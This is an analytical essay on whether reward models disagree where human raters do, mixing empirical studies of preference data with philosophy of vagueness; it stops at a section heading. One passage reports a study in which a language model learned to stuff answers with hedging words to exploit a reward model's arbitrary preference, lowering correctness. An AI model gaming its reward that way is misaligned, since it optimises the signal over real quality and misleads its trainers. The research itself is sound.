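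The safety score was informative on RewardBench, where it ranked the refusal higher for 87% of dangerous requests and 95% of offensive ones. In the post's most striking result, the helpfulness score matched only 43% of the human choices in 800 Anthropic pairs. But these were the first 800 pairs in the file, and many or all of them may have come from the harmlessness task, where a score below 50% would be unsurprising because the less harmful response is often the less helpful one. The post is one person's unreviewed work on one reward model, so it is a better reason to doubt the labels than to conclude that they are wrong.

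Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the same overlap inside their small models by identifying the 10% of neurons most active on each specialist's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of the combined set, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. Switching off the shared neurons in models trained on both qualities lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one quality lowered it by about a point or less.

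They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists usually moved accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, there was almost no pattern. This suggests that, at least in small models, the same neurons carry conflicting information about the two qualities, which would make it hard to determine a separate weight for each.

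## Do reward models disagree where people disagree?

The evidence that reward models disagree most where people disagree is weaker than theory suggests. Reward models often give decisive scores to pairs that divided their raters, and two models can also rank a pair differently when people do not dispute it. In theory, when raters split evenly on two responses, Bradley-Terry training should push the two scores together, so a different seed or base model could easily reverse their order. Disagreement between two models would then be an easy way to detect a split among people.

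### How often raters split, and over what

Most public datasets don't show where people disagree, because they give each pair of responses a single label, taken from one rater or merged from several judgments. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets.

In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose one response or called a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. The team counted a one-point difference between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, so a reward model that uses this release isn't trained on them.

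A pair of responses counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences most, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two datasets collected judgments differently, so the gap between them may not reflect how contested their prompts are.

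Careless mistakes could produce as many splits as MultiPref contains, so these rates alone don't show that raters want different things. Suppose every pair has a better response and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time. Two raters would then agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did, but four raters would be unanimous on only about half.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and developed a list of ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair.

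| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example of what the responses did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Described a database server, or played the part of one |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Used 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Compared two kinds of hot pot by feature, or under a heading for each |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Gave two different nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans |
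| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Explained Schrödinger's cat in more or less technical terms |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Listed ways to physically discipline a pet, or rejected the idea |
| Model capabilities | 4% | 4% | Attempted a garbled sum, or called it impossible to evaluate |
| Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% | Designed a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declined |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | Rejected a loaded question about an ethnic group in two ways |
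| Errors | 14% | 24% | Named two different algorithms for the same math problem |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The team concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved individual preferences or different readings of the request, while 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other involved errors. Some of the disagreements involving errors may also reflect real differences of opinion, because two people can notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

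The disagreements in the safety and refusal categories all come from MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A disagreement over the fasting plan would probably belong in one of these categories. But many of these MultiPref disagreements are about how to refuse, and both responses may be equally harmless.

The percentages come from small samples, at most 150 pairs per dataset. Three of the authors labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the causes (kappa 0.58 to 0.59). They inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters. When one response is much longer than the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but the same rater might still choose differently the next day. The list is good evidence that most split pairs differ in something people could reasonably care about, but weaker evidence that each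 rater has a stable preference.

### One true score, or several points of view

Another approach treats the same splits as differences in rater quality. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that each response has one true score and that raters differ in how closely they follow it. The chance that a rater prefers A to B becomes

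P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

where s measures that rater's expertise or "rationality". Suppose the fasting plan's true score is 0.8 higher than the refusal's. A rater with s = 1 chooses the plan 69% of the time, and one with s = 0.25 chooses it 55% of the time. To choose the refusal more often than not, a rater needs a negative s, which the paper interprets as non-expert or even adversarial behavior.

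That is plausible for a math problem and much less so for the necklace question. Someone who reliably prefers a 53-word response to a 356-word one isn't misperceiving the true score. The approach is still useful because it gives a confidence interval for the difference between two scores, which shows whether the difference could be estimation error. If the interval includes zero, the order of the two responses means little.

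### Decisive scores on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score split pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every rater's label separately. For pairs held out of training, they recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. A value of 50% would mean the model scored both responses equally.

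| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters split | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters split, with significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about split pairs as about pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, they were only slightly less confident about split pairs. They were least confident about ties, so their confidence did drop when two responses were similar. But the responses in a split pair often differ conspicuously, and each has something in its favor.

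Training on every label lowered confidence but didn't fix this. On MultiPref, the model trained on all labels had an average confidence of 64.7% and matched 64.8% of individual judgments, so its confidence was about right overall but didn't distinguish contested pairs from the rest.

This weakens the argument that reward models should reverse their preferences on pairs that divide people. A preference probability of 80% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4, which the small change in scores from a different random seed is unlikely to reverse. If several reward models have learned the same preference, such as one for longer answers, they will agree on a pair that divides people.

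LLM judges can have such leanings. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a standard prompt and found that it declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that split raters and 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. When the split was between an answer and a refusal, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge chose that one 77% of the time. The judge might therefore favor the fasting plan over a refusal, and a refusal that sends the user to a doctor over one that doesn't. These results come from one judging setup, so they don't show how often different judges share such leanings.

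### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a sharp split among raters. Distributional reward models are designed to separate the two by predicting a range of scores for each response. In the main version by Zhang and colleagues, the network outputs the mean and variance of a response's score across raters. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted share of raters in each category matches the raters' labels.

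In an invented example, the fasting plan's score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the refusal's has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two scores vary independently, the model predicts that 26% of raters will significantly prefer the plan and 10% will significantly prefer the refusal. If both standard deviations were 0.3, the average gap would still be half a point, but the model would predict that about 1% will significantly prefer the plan and almost nobody will significantly prefer the refusal.

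The team measured how well each model could identify split pairs. For ordinary reward models, it treated a small score gap as the sign of a split. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random split pair shows a stronger sign of a split than a random non-split pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Spotting splits, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Spotting splits, HelpSteer2 |
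|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 65.1% | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron, Llama 70B | 63.8% | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings of 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

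Every ordinary reward model, including the two published ones, did slightly worse than guessing. The model that predicts a mean and a variance did better without losing accuracy. The last model in the table predicts what share of raters would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s. An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest and would leave many disagreements among raters undetected.

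The team used the last model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by an LLM judge, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses answered and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the answer every time. In 8, the request was underspecified.

Later work also trains on the raters' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses vote shares from four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to fit models that predict a mean and standard deviation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead fits eight reward models together, so that the share of models favoring a response matches the share of people who chose it. If three of four raters prefer the fasting plan, a single reward model can only rank it first or second, but six of the eight models can rank it first. Ensembles of two to four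 models matched the votes better than any single ranking could, even one that always sided with the majority.

Reward models can therefore be trained to disagree where people do. But these eight models do so because training rewarded them for it, so they provide little evidence about whether independently developed models would too.

### Matching the average of 25 raters

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more judgments per response in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 50 prompts with no single right answer. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the responses in each of 500 pairs. The team had filtered out toxic requests, so the results mainly concern helpfulness.

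Six reward models with high RewardBench scores then scored the same responses. The table shows how their scores correlated with the average human judgment. The column for similar quality leaves out the roughly one-fifth of responses with unusually high or low average ratings. The second-to-last column keeps the 375 of the 500 pairs that raters most often called similar, and the last column keeps the 375 on which they disagreed most.

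| Reward model | All responses | Responses of similar quality | All pairs | Most similar pairs | Most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 27B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
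| Nemotron, Llama 70B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The correlations were modest overall, and the smallest of the six models matched human ratings best. All the correlations were lower for similar responses and for pairs that raters disputed. For individual responses, the Tulu model's correlation dropped from 0.46 overall to 0.32 on the 16% that divided raters most, and to about zero on the most divisive 4%, which is only 30 responses. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also found that reward models match human judgments less well on subjective examples, such as prompts with several correct answers.

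Some of this drop is a statistical effect. When human averages lie close together, there is less variation for a reward model to predict, so the correlation falls even if the model scores responses as well as before. For example, if leaving out the unusual responses reduced the spread of human averages by 30%, a correlation of 0.46 would fall to about 0.34, close to the 0.35 observed for the Tulu model. Disputed pairs have a similar problem, because their average preference is usually close to zero.

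The results show that a reward model's ranking of two disputed responses barely predicts which one people prefer on average. The results don't show whether reward models disagree with each other about such responses. Two models whose rankings barely correlate with people's could rank responses almost identically, if they share irrelevant preferences, or their rankings could be unrelated.

### A forced order on equally good responses

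People also rate many responses as equally good, and a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues call the result oversensitivity: different scores for responses of equal quality. They explain it with a simple model in which quality comes in whole-number levels and

score = s × quality level + deviation.

The deviation depends on things other than quality and always lies strictly between −s/2 and s/2. Any two deviations therefore differ by less than s, the gap between neighboring quality levels. So the better response always scores higher, and the reward model gets a perfect score on any benchmark with one right answer per item. But when two responses have the same quality, their deviations alone decide which scores higher.

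To measure this, the team defined specificity as the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than a small tolerance. If deviations are spread evenly over their range and the tolerance is a fraction ε of the gap between levels, specificity is ε(2 − ε). With a tolerance of 10% of the gap, specificity is 19%, so even with this otherwise perfect reward model, scores would differ by more than the tolerance for 81% of equally good pairs.

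Four published reward models showed the same pattern on the Ties items of RewardBench 2, which have several right answers each. The middle column shows how often a right answer scored above a wrong one by more than the tolerance, which was 10% of the spread of scores for a prompt.

| Reward model | Right answer clearly above wrong one | Equally good answers scored alike |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
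| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

Two such models could disagree often even if they differed only on pairs of equally good responses. If their deviations were independent, they would agree on every pair with a real difference in quality and rank half of the equally good pairs in opposite orders. If two in five pairs in a test were equally good, the models would disagree on 20% of all pairs, about the same rate as Google's reward models with different pretraining seeds. This doesn't show that ties explain Google's figure, since nobody measured how many of those pairs people would call ties.

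In practice, the deviations aren't independent. Skywork V1 and ArmoRM rank five of the correct answers to the Wimbledon question almost identically. Both put Djokovic, Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei in the same order, above Cabal and Farah, and of the ten pairs they disagree only on Cabal and Farah. Both score Strýcová above Hsieh, although the two won the women's doubles together and nothing in the question makes Strýcová a better answer.

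Viswanathan and colleagues also showed that language models can learn to exploit such arbitrary preferences. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, one response was correct and the other incorrect. In the remaining 20%, both were equally correct, but one contained hedging words such as "possibly". During reinforcement learning, the language model filled its answers with hedges, and correctness eventually declined.

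Their remedy is to give responses the same reward when the reward model can't reliably tell them apart. The method scores each response four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount. Grouping raised specificity for all four models, though GRM's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. It improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 training comparisons on math and instruction following, and made no clear difference in the other 14.

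The method needs responses of equal quality, which is easy to establish for correct answers to a factual question. But an even vote between a fasting plan and a refusal could mean that the two are equally good, or that half the raters think one is much better and half think the other is.

### Human and model splits on the same pairs

The direct test would be to correlate how evenly people split on each of many response pairs with how evenly a set of independently trained reward models split on the same pairs. No published study appears to report that correlation.

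*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) partly answers this question. Five models, trained to compare two responses directly, judged 37,614 comparisons. Their average verdict was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they varied least and 59.4% on the tenth where they varied most, so variation between the models does signal difficulty. But another model supplied the right answers, so the experiment had no data on where people disagree.

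The closest comparisons come from image classification. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) used an ensemble to identify emotions in photographs of faces. The uncertainty that came from differences between members had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human disagreement. The uncertainty within individual members' predictions had a slightly higher correlation, 0.66. Each member was trained on single labels, not the distribution of votes, so the ensemble wasn't simply reproducing splits in its training data.

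*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. All eight models gave the same answer while people disagreed in 50.4% of cases on a set of images of everyday objects and animals, and in 33.5% on a set of faces. These figures probably overstate how often the models missed real ambiguity, because both sets have many human labels per image and one person's mistake can count as disagreement. Judging a response is also a different task from labeling an image, so neither study gives a reliable estimate for reward models.

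Jiang and colleagues already have the data for a direct test, with 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs and scores from six reward models on the same responses. They compared each model with the human average but did not compare the models with each other. A study using these data would need to separate pairs that most people call a tie from pairs on which people hold strong opposite preferences, because both produce an even vote. The reward models trained on MultiPref were much less confident about ties, so flips may be more common on ties than on pairs where people strongly disagree.

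## What would it mean for "helpful" or "harmless" to be indeterminate?

An even split among raters doesn't show whether half of them missed a right answer or the case is indeterminate, with nothing in the meaning or use of "helpful" or "harmless" to settle it.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gives an artificial example. Suppose the word "nice", applied to numbers, has only two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't cover 14, so someone who hesitates to call it nice hasn't made an arithmetic mistake, and learning more about the number wouldn't help.

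"Helpful" and "harmless" have no such short list of rules, so it is harder to tell where their meaning runs out. Raters could split over the fasting plan and the refusal for at least six reasons:

| Reason for the split | In the fasting case | Is there a fact to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error | A rater overlooks the plan's warnings | Yes, by reading more carefully |
| Missing context | One rater imagines a healthy adult, another a diabetic | Usually, once someone supplies the context |
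| Difference in taste | One rater likes a detailed schedule, another a short reply | Yes about what each person likes, disputed beyond that |
| Borderline vagueness | Three days lies between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous fasts | Disputed |
| Several criteria without fixed weights | One rater cares more about the user's choice, another about the risk | Disputed |
| Unforeseen case | A chatbot gives the same plan to a million strangers | Perhaps not, until people extend the word |

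Adding context often still leaves borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "tall". Specifying "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" removes an ambiguity, but some of those men are still borderline. Similarly, a chatbot could ask for the user's age and medical history, and it might still be unclear whether a three-day fast is harmless for that person.

### Can both raters be right?

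In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) asks whether two people can contradict each other without either making a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Both have seen plenty of each painter's work and thought about it carefully. Most people would say that neither is at fault.

A short argument seems to rule this out. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

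Kölbel avoids the conclusion by making truth relative to a perspective, which assigns true or false to each claim. Making a mistake then means believing something that is untrue from one's own perspective. Some claims still allow no faultless disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a room contains 25 chairs, one of them is wrong, because the rules for using those concepts, unlike the rules for "tasty", require everyone to reach the same answer.

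The fasting question involves both kinds of claim. Whether three days without food would injure this user is a matter of fact, like the number of chairs. Whether a long schedule is better than a short reply is more like a matter of taste. How much risk an adult may reasonably take is harder to place, though Kölbel lists moral value among the candidates for faultless disagreement. If raters can disagree and each be right from their own perspective, no single ranking of the responses will be right for all of them.

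Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the more conservative view that in at least some of these cases, one person believes something false, and the disagreement is faultless only in that each person followed the norms for forming beliefs. On this view, two careful raters who disagree could both be blameless even if there is a fact about which response is better.

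### Criteria without fixed weights

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagines a sport like skittles with no points and no judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. Every bowler needs some speed, direction and swerve, but one team's supporters value speed most and another's value direction. Each group can point to real merits in its team's play, and no general principle decides which group is right.

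Gallie thinks disputes about art, democracy and social justice are like disputes between supporters of rival teams. They are genuine disputes because evidence and argument count in them, even though neither can end them. A brilliant display of fast bowling may give a wavering supporter of another team good reason to switch, and committed opponents can recognize its force without switching.

Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Helpful" seems to meet the first four:

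- The word expresses approval of an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank the importance of those parts differently.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.

"Harmless" fits less well, because it mostly describes the absence of damage, which is hardly an achievement.

The fifth condition is that people know others use the word differently and defend their own use against those other uses. Staff who write labeling instructions may do this, but a crowdworker choosing between two responses need not. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from two concepts that share a name. All sides must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that competition between their uses sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved. A good doctor might be an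 exemplar of helpful advice about fasting. It is much less clear that competition between uses of "helpful" improves anything, so the word only partly fits Gallie's account.

A split vote is weak evidence that a concept is contested in this sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*, the critic Clarke distinguished a concept that people merely dispute from one that partly causes the dispute. Raters might disagree about the fasting plan because they have different interests, or because some know little about fasting.

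### Cases nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most ordinary terms have what he called open texture. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he explains that we can't completely foresee the conditions in which we will use a term, so there will always be a margin of uncertainty. One of his examples is a metal that passes every known test for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation. People apply the word "gold" without difficulty, but their usage may not determine whether this metal counts as gold. A term can therefore have open texture even if every case people have met so far is clear.

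People learned to call advice harmless mainly when one person advised another. Suppose a chatbot gives the same fasting plan to a million strangers and it injures 50 of them. One could call the response harmless because it is safe for nearly everyone, or harmful because it is almost certain to injure someone. The case isn't entirely new, since the author of a popular diet book faces the same question. But if past usage gives no answer, there is none to discover, and people will have to decide how to extend the word.

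*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. If nobody foresaw a case, that is a fact about what people knew, and the meaning of "harmless" might still settle the case once it arises.

### Truth on every way of being precise

Borderline vagueness arises even in ordinary cases. Skipping breakfast is harmless for most adults and a 40-day water fast is not, but no particular hour of fasting seems to mark the boundary.

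Fine's theory, supervaluationism, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. There are many ways to make a vague word precise, and the admissible ones respect what the word already means. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose that the admissible limits for a harmless fast, for a given person, run from 48 to 96 hours. Then "A 12-hour fast is harmless" is true and "A 30-day fast is harmless" is false. "A 72-hour fast is harmless" is neither, because some admissible limits make it true and others make it false.

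Fine argues that a simpler approach, adding a third truth value called "indefinite", can't do the same job. Take a blob of color on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line makes the blob both, but "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite. Joining two indefinite sentences with "and" can give either a false sentence or an indefinite one, so the values of the parts can't determine the value of the whole. Fine calls such logical links between borderline claims penumbral connections.

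### Reward models as precise versions of "helpful"

Because a reward model ranks responses almost without ties, it looks like one way of making "helpful" precise. Let M be the set of admissible reward models. Then

A is determinately more helpful than B if r(x, A) > r(x, B) for every r in M.

If some models in M rank A higher and others rank B higher, it is indeterminate which is more helpful.

The same test works for "better overall", where the models may differ only in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. In the earlier invented example, the plan's lead over the refusal was 2w − (1 − w), where w is the weight on helpfulness. The plan therefore scored higher if w was more than one third. It is determinately better if the admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.8, but if they run from 0.2 to 0.6, it is indeterminate which response is better.

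Indeterminacy is different from a tie. Suppose someone adds a warning to the plan that raises its harmlessness score by 0.1 and leaves its helpfulness score unchanged. The new plan beats the old one by 0.1(1 − w), which is positive for every weight below 1. If the old plan had exactly tied with the refusal, the new plan would now beat the refusal. But its lead over the refusal is

2w − 0.9(1 − w) = 2.9w − 0.9,

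which is positive only if w is above about 0.31. With admissible weights from 0.2 to 0.6, it is still indeterminate whether the new plan or the refusal is better, although the new plan is determinately better than the old one. Raters who press "tie" because they can't rank two responses may therefore be recording something other than equal quality.

### Which reward models are admissible?

One objection to this analogy is that a reward model may be wrong. For example, ArmoRM scored Jack Sock above two actual Wimbledon winners. If ArmoRM belonged to M, it would be indeterminate whether a right answer is better than a wrong one, which is absurd.

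Shared errors cause the opposite problem. If every model in M has learned to favor longer answers, the definition makes the longer answer determinately better, even if no careful person would agree. We therefore need a standard other than agreement among the models for choosing which ones belong to M.

Fine's theory provides part of such a standard. A precise version of a word must keep all the clear cases, so a reward model that ranks a clearly worse response higher is not admissible. The model must also respect penumbral connections. For example, if it treats a three-day fast as harmless for someone, it must treat a two-day fast as harmless for that person under the same conditions.

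These tests need a list of clear cases and connections, which can only come from how competent people use the words. Passing the tests may also not be enough. A reward model could get every clear case right and still rank equally good answers by how often they contain "possibly". That ranking would contradict nothing people are sure of, but hardly anyone would accept it as a more precise idea of helpfulness. Fine officially leaves "admissible" undefined, so his theory gives the consequences of a set of admissible versions but no way to find them.

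"Admissible" is also vague. Fine describes a man with slightly fewer hairs than someone who is borderline bald, and says he may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Likewise, there may be no sharp line between pairs of responses that have a determinate order and pairs that don't.

Fine later gave up supervaluationism for a theory in which vagueness belongs to a range of cases, not to any single case. On that theory, "harmless" could lack a sharp boundary somewhere between a 12-hour and a 30-day fast, but it would be a mistake to call the three-day fast itself indeterminate.

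### A fact nobody can know

*Vagueness* (Williamson, 1994) defends epistemicism, the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, if someone removes grains from a heap one at a time, it stops being a heap when one particular grain is removed, but we can't know which. By the same reasoning, there is an exact length at which a fast stops being harmless for a given person.

Wright (1995) points out in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that an epistemicist must explain both why such sharp boundaries should exist and why we can't know where they are. The usual explanation of why we can't know is that knowledge needs a margin for error. The boundary depends on how everyone uses the word, and slightly different usage would have put it somewhere else. Someone who correctly judges that a fast just inside the boundary is harmless could easily have been wrong, so the judgment isn't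 knowledge. Explaining why the boundary exists at all is harder, because it is hard to see how people's loose usage could pick out one exact hour.

If epistemicism is true, two reward models could get every knowable case right and still disagree. Suppose both are trained on unlimited data in which every label records something people can know. One puts the limit for a harmless fast at 60 hours and the other at 80. They disagree about a 72-hour fast, and one of them is wrong, but no human label could show which.

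Supervaluationists would also expect these two models to disagree, since both limits could be admissible. The theories make the same predictions about scores and votes, and differ only over whether there is a truth that the votes don't reveal, so disagreement among reward models can't show which theory is right, however good the models are. Neither theory would give a developer a correct label for the 72-hour fast.

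Wright offers a position between the two. According to the abstract of *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a case is definite if at least one of two conflicting verdicts must involve a cognitive shortcoming. It is borderline if both verdicts can be beyond criticism, and borderline cases need not be gaps between truth and falsehood. On this view, a more practical question about a split vote is whether at least one of the raters must have made a mistake.

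### Does each reward model have its own concept?

One could also deny that the two reward models disagree. On this view, "helpful-1" means whatever the first model scores highly, and "helpful-2" means whatever the second does. The plan is more helpful-1, the refusal is more helpful-2, and the two claims are compatible. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe disputes like this as "merely verbal" and perhaps not disagreements at all.

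Kölbel argues against a similar view about taste, on which "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". Suppose that on Monday someone believes both that Matisse is better and that she prefers him, but by Wednesday she has looked at more paintings and changed her mind. She can now say that her belief that Matisse is better was false and her belief that she preferred him was true, so they can't have been the same belief. Developers make similar judgments when they retrain a reward model because it scored some responses wrongly. If the old model's scores had defined what "helpful" meant for that model, they could never have been wrong.

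Developers trained both models to predict human judgments. In the invented example from the first section, one model's scores imply that 69% of raters would choose the fasting plan, and the other's imply 23%. If both predictions concern the same group of raters under the same instructions, they can't both be right. This holds even if "helpful" is indeterminate here, because there is still a fact about how those raters would vote.

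Gallie answers the same objection similarly. Supporters who value speed and those who value direction are arguing about one championship because both accept the same exemplar of how to play. The shared body of human judgments plays that role for reward models.

This reply works best for copies of a reward model that differ only in their seeds. It doesn't work for Tanwar and Atanasova's two kinds of specialist model, which learned from different labels. Published reward models often fall in between, since their raters and instructions differ. The 69% could be correct for one group of raters and the 23% for another. The predictions would then be compatible because they are about different people, and the developer would have to decide whose judgments to use.

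The reply also weakens the supervaluationist analogy, because people adopt a way of making "helpful" precise, whereas a score that predicts votes is accurate or inaccurate. A reward model comes closer to being a way of making "helpful" precise when a developer adopts its ranking as the standard for training an assistant.

### Rating tasks with several correct answers

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating, because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because raters have principled disagreements. Evaluators of LLM judges usually ignore this possibility. They ask each rater for one answer, take the majority answer as correct, and count how often a judge matches it.

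The team compares this forced choice with a response set, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose raters split evenly between the fasting plan and the refusal when they have to choose one. This could happen because half accept only the plan and half only the refusal, or because all of them accept both and pick one at random. If a judge picks the plan, half the raters would reject its answer in the first case, but none would in the second.

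In Guerdan and colleagues' model, a rater's vote depends on which answers the rater would accept after careful thought, any mistakes in reporting them, and how the rater chooses when more than one is acceptable. They prove that even without mistakes, forced choices reveal the set of answers each rater accepts only if every possible set has its own option. A yes-or-no question has no option for raters who accept both answers. Adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable fixes this.

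The team then tested five older commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The human ratings were forced choices, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" merged into one category, so the team had to assume how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". A comment counted as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label. The table shows how often the selected judge made the same decision as the human raters.

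| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Selected by matching the majority | Selected using response sets | Best judge available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Mistral Small, 6% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% |
| 10% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 66% | Mistral Small, 26% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 66% |
| 20% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Mistral Small, 52% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% |
| 30% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 55% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% | Mistral Small, 84% |
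| 40% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% | Mistral Small, 100% |

The usual method always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5. At an assumed share of 30%, that judge did about a third worse than the best one, which appears to be the source of the paper's headline 34% figure. But when the assumed share was low, the response-set measure in the table, which compares the judge's and the raters' acceptance rates for each answer, did far worse than the usual method.

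Mistral Small's rise from 6% to 100% suggests that it called nearly every comment toxic, and that the highest assumed share made nearly every comment count as toxic. The table is therefore poor evidence that Mistral Small is a good judge, but it does show that the choice of judge can depend on how many raters would accept a second answer, which forced choices don't record.

The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is broader. According to a summary on daily.dev, it tested nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, and forced-choice measures again selected worse judges.

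Guerdan and colleagues use "indeterminate" more broadly than the philosophers do. A rater might accept both the plan and the refusal because the two seem equally good, because the answer depends on the user's health, or because "helpful" doesn't settle the matter. An epistemicist might also accept both while believing that one is in fact better. Response sets can show that people find more than one answer acceptable, but raters would have to explain their choices for us to know why.

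## What evidence could separate indeterminacy from noise?

When two good reward models keep disagreeing about a pair of responses, it is tempting to conclude that the question has no answer. In the fasting case, the argument would run like this:

1. Both reward models learned from competent judgments about which responses are helpful and harmless.
2. Both match such judgments equally often on new pairs.
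3. They still rank the fasting plan and the refusal in opposite orders.
4. If one response really were better, two models this good would agree on it.
5. So neither response is really better, and the case is indeterminate.

### Problems with the argument

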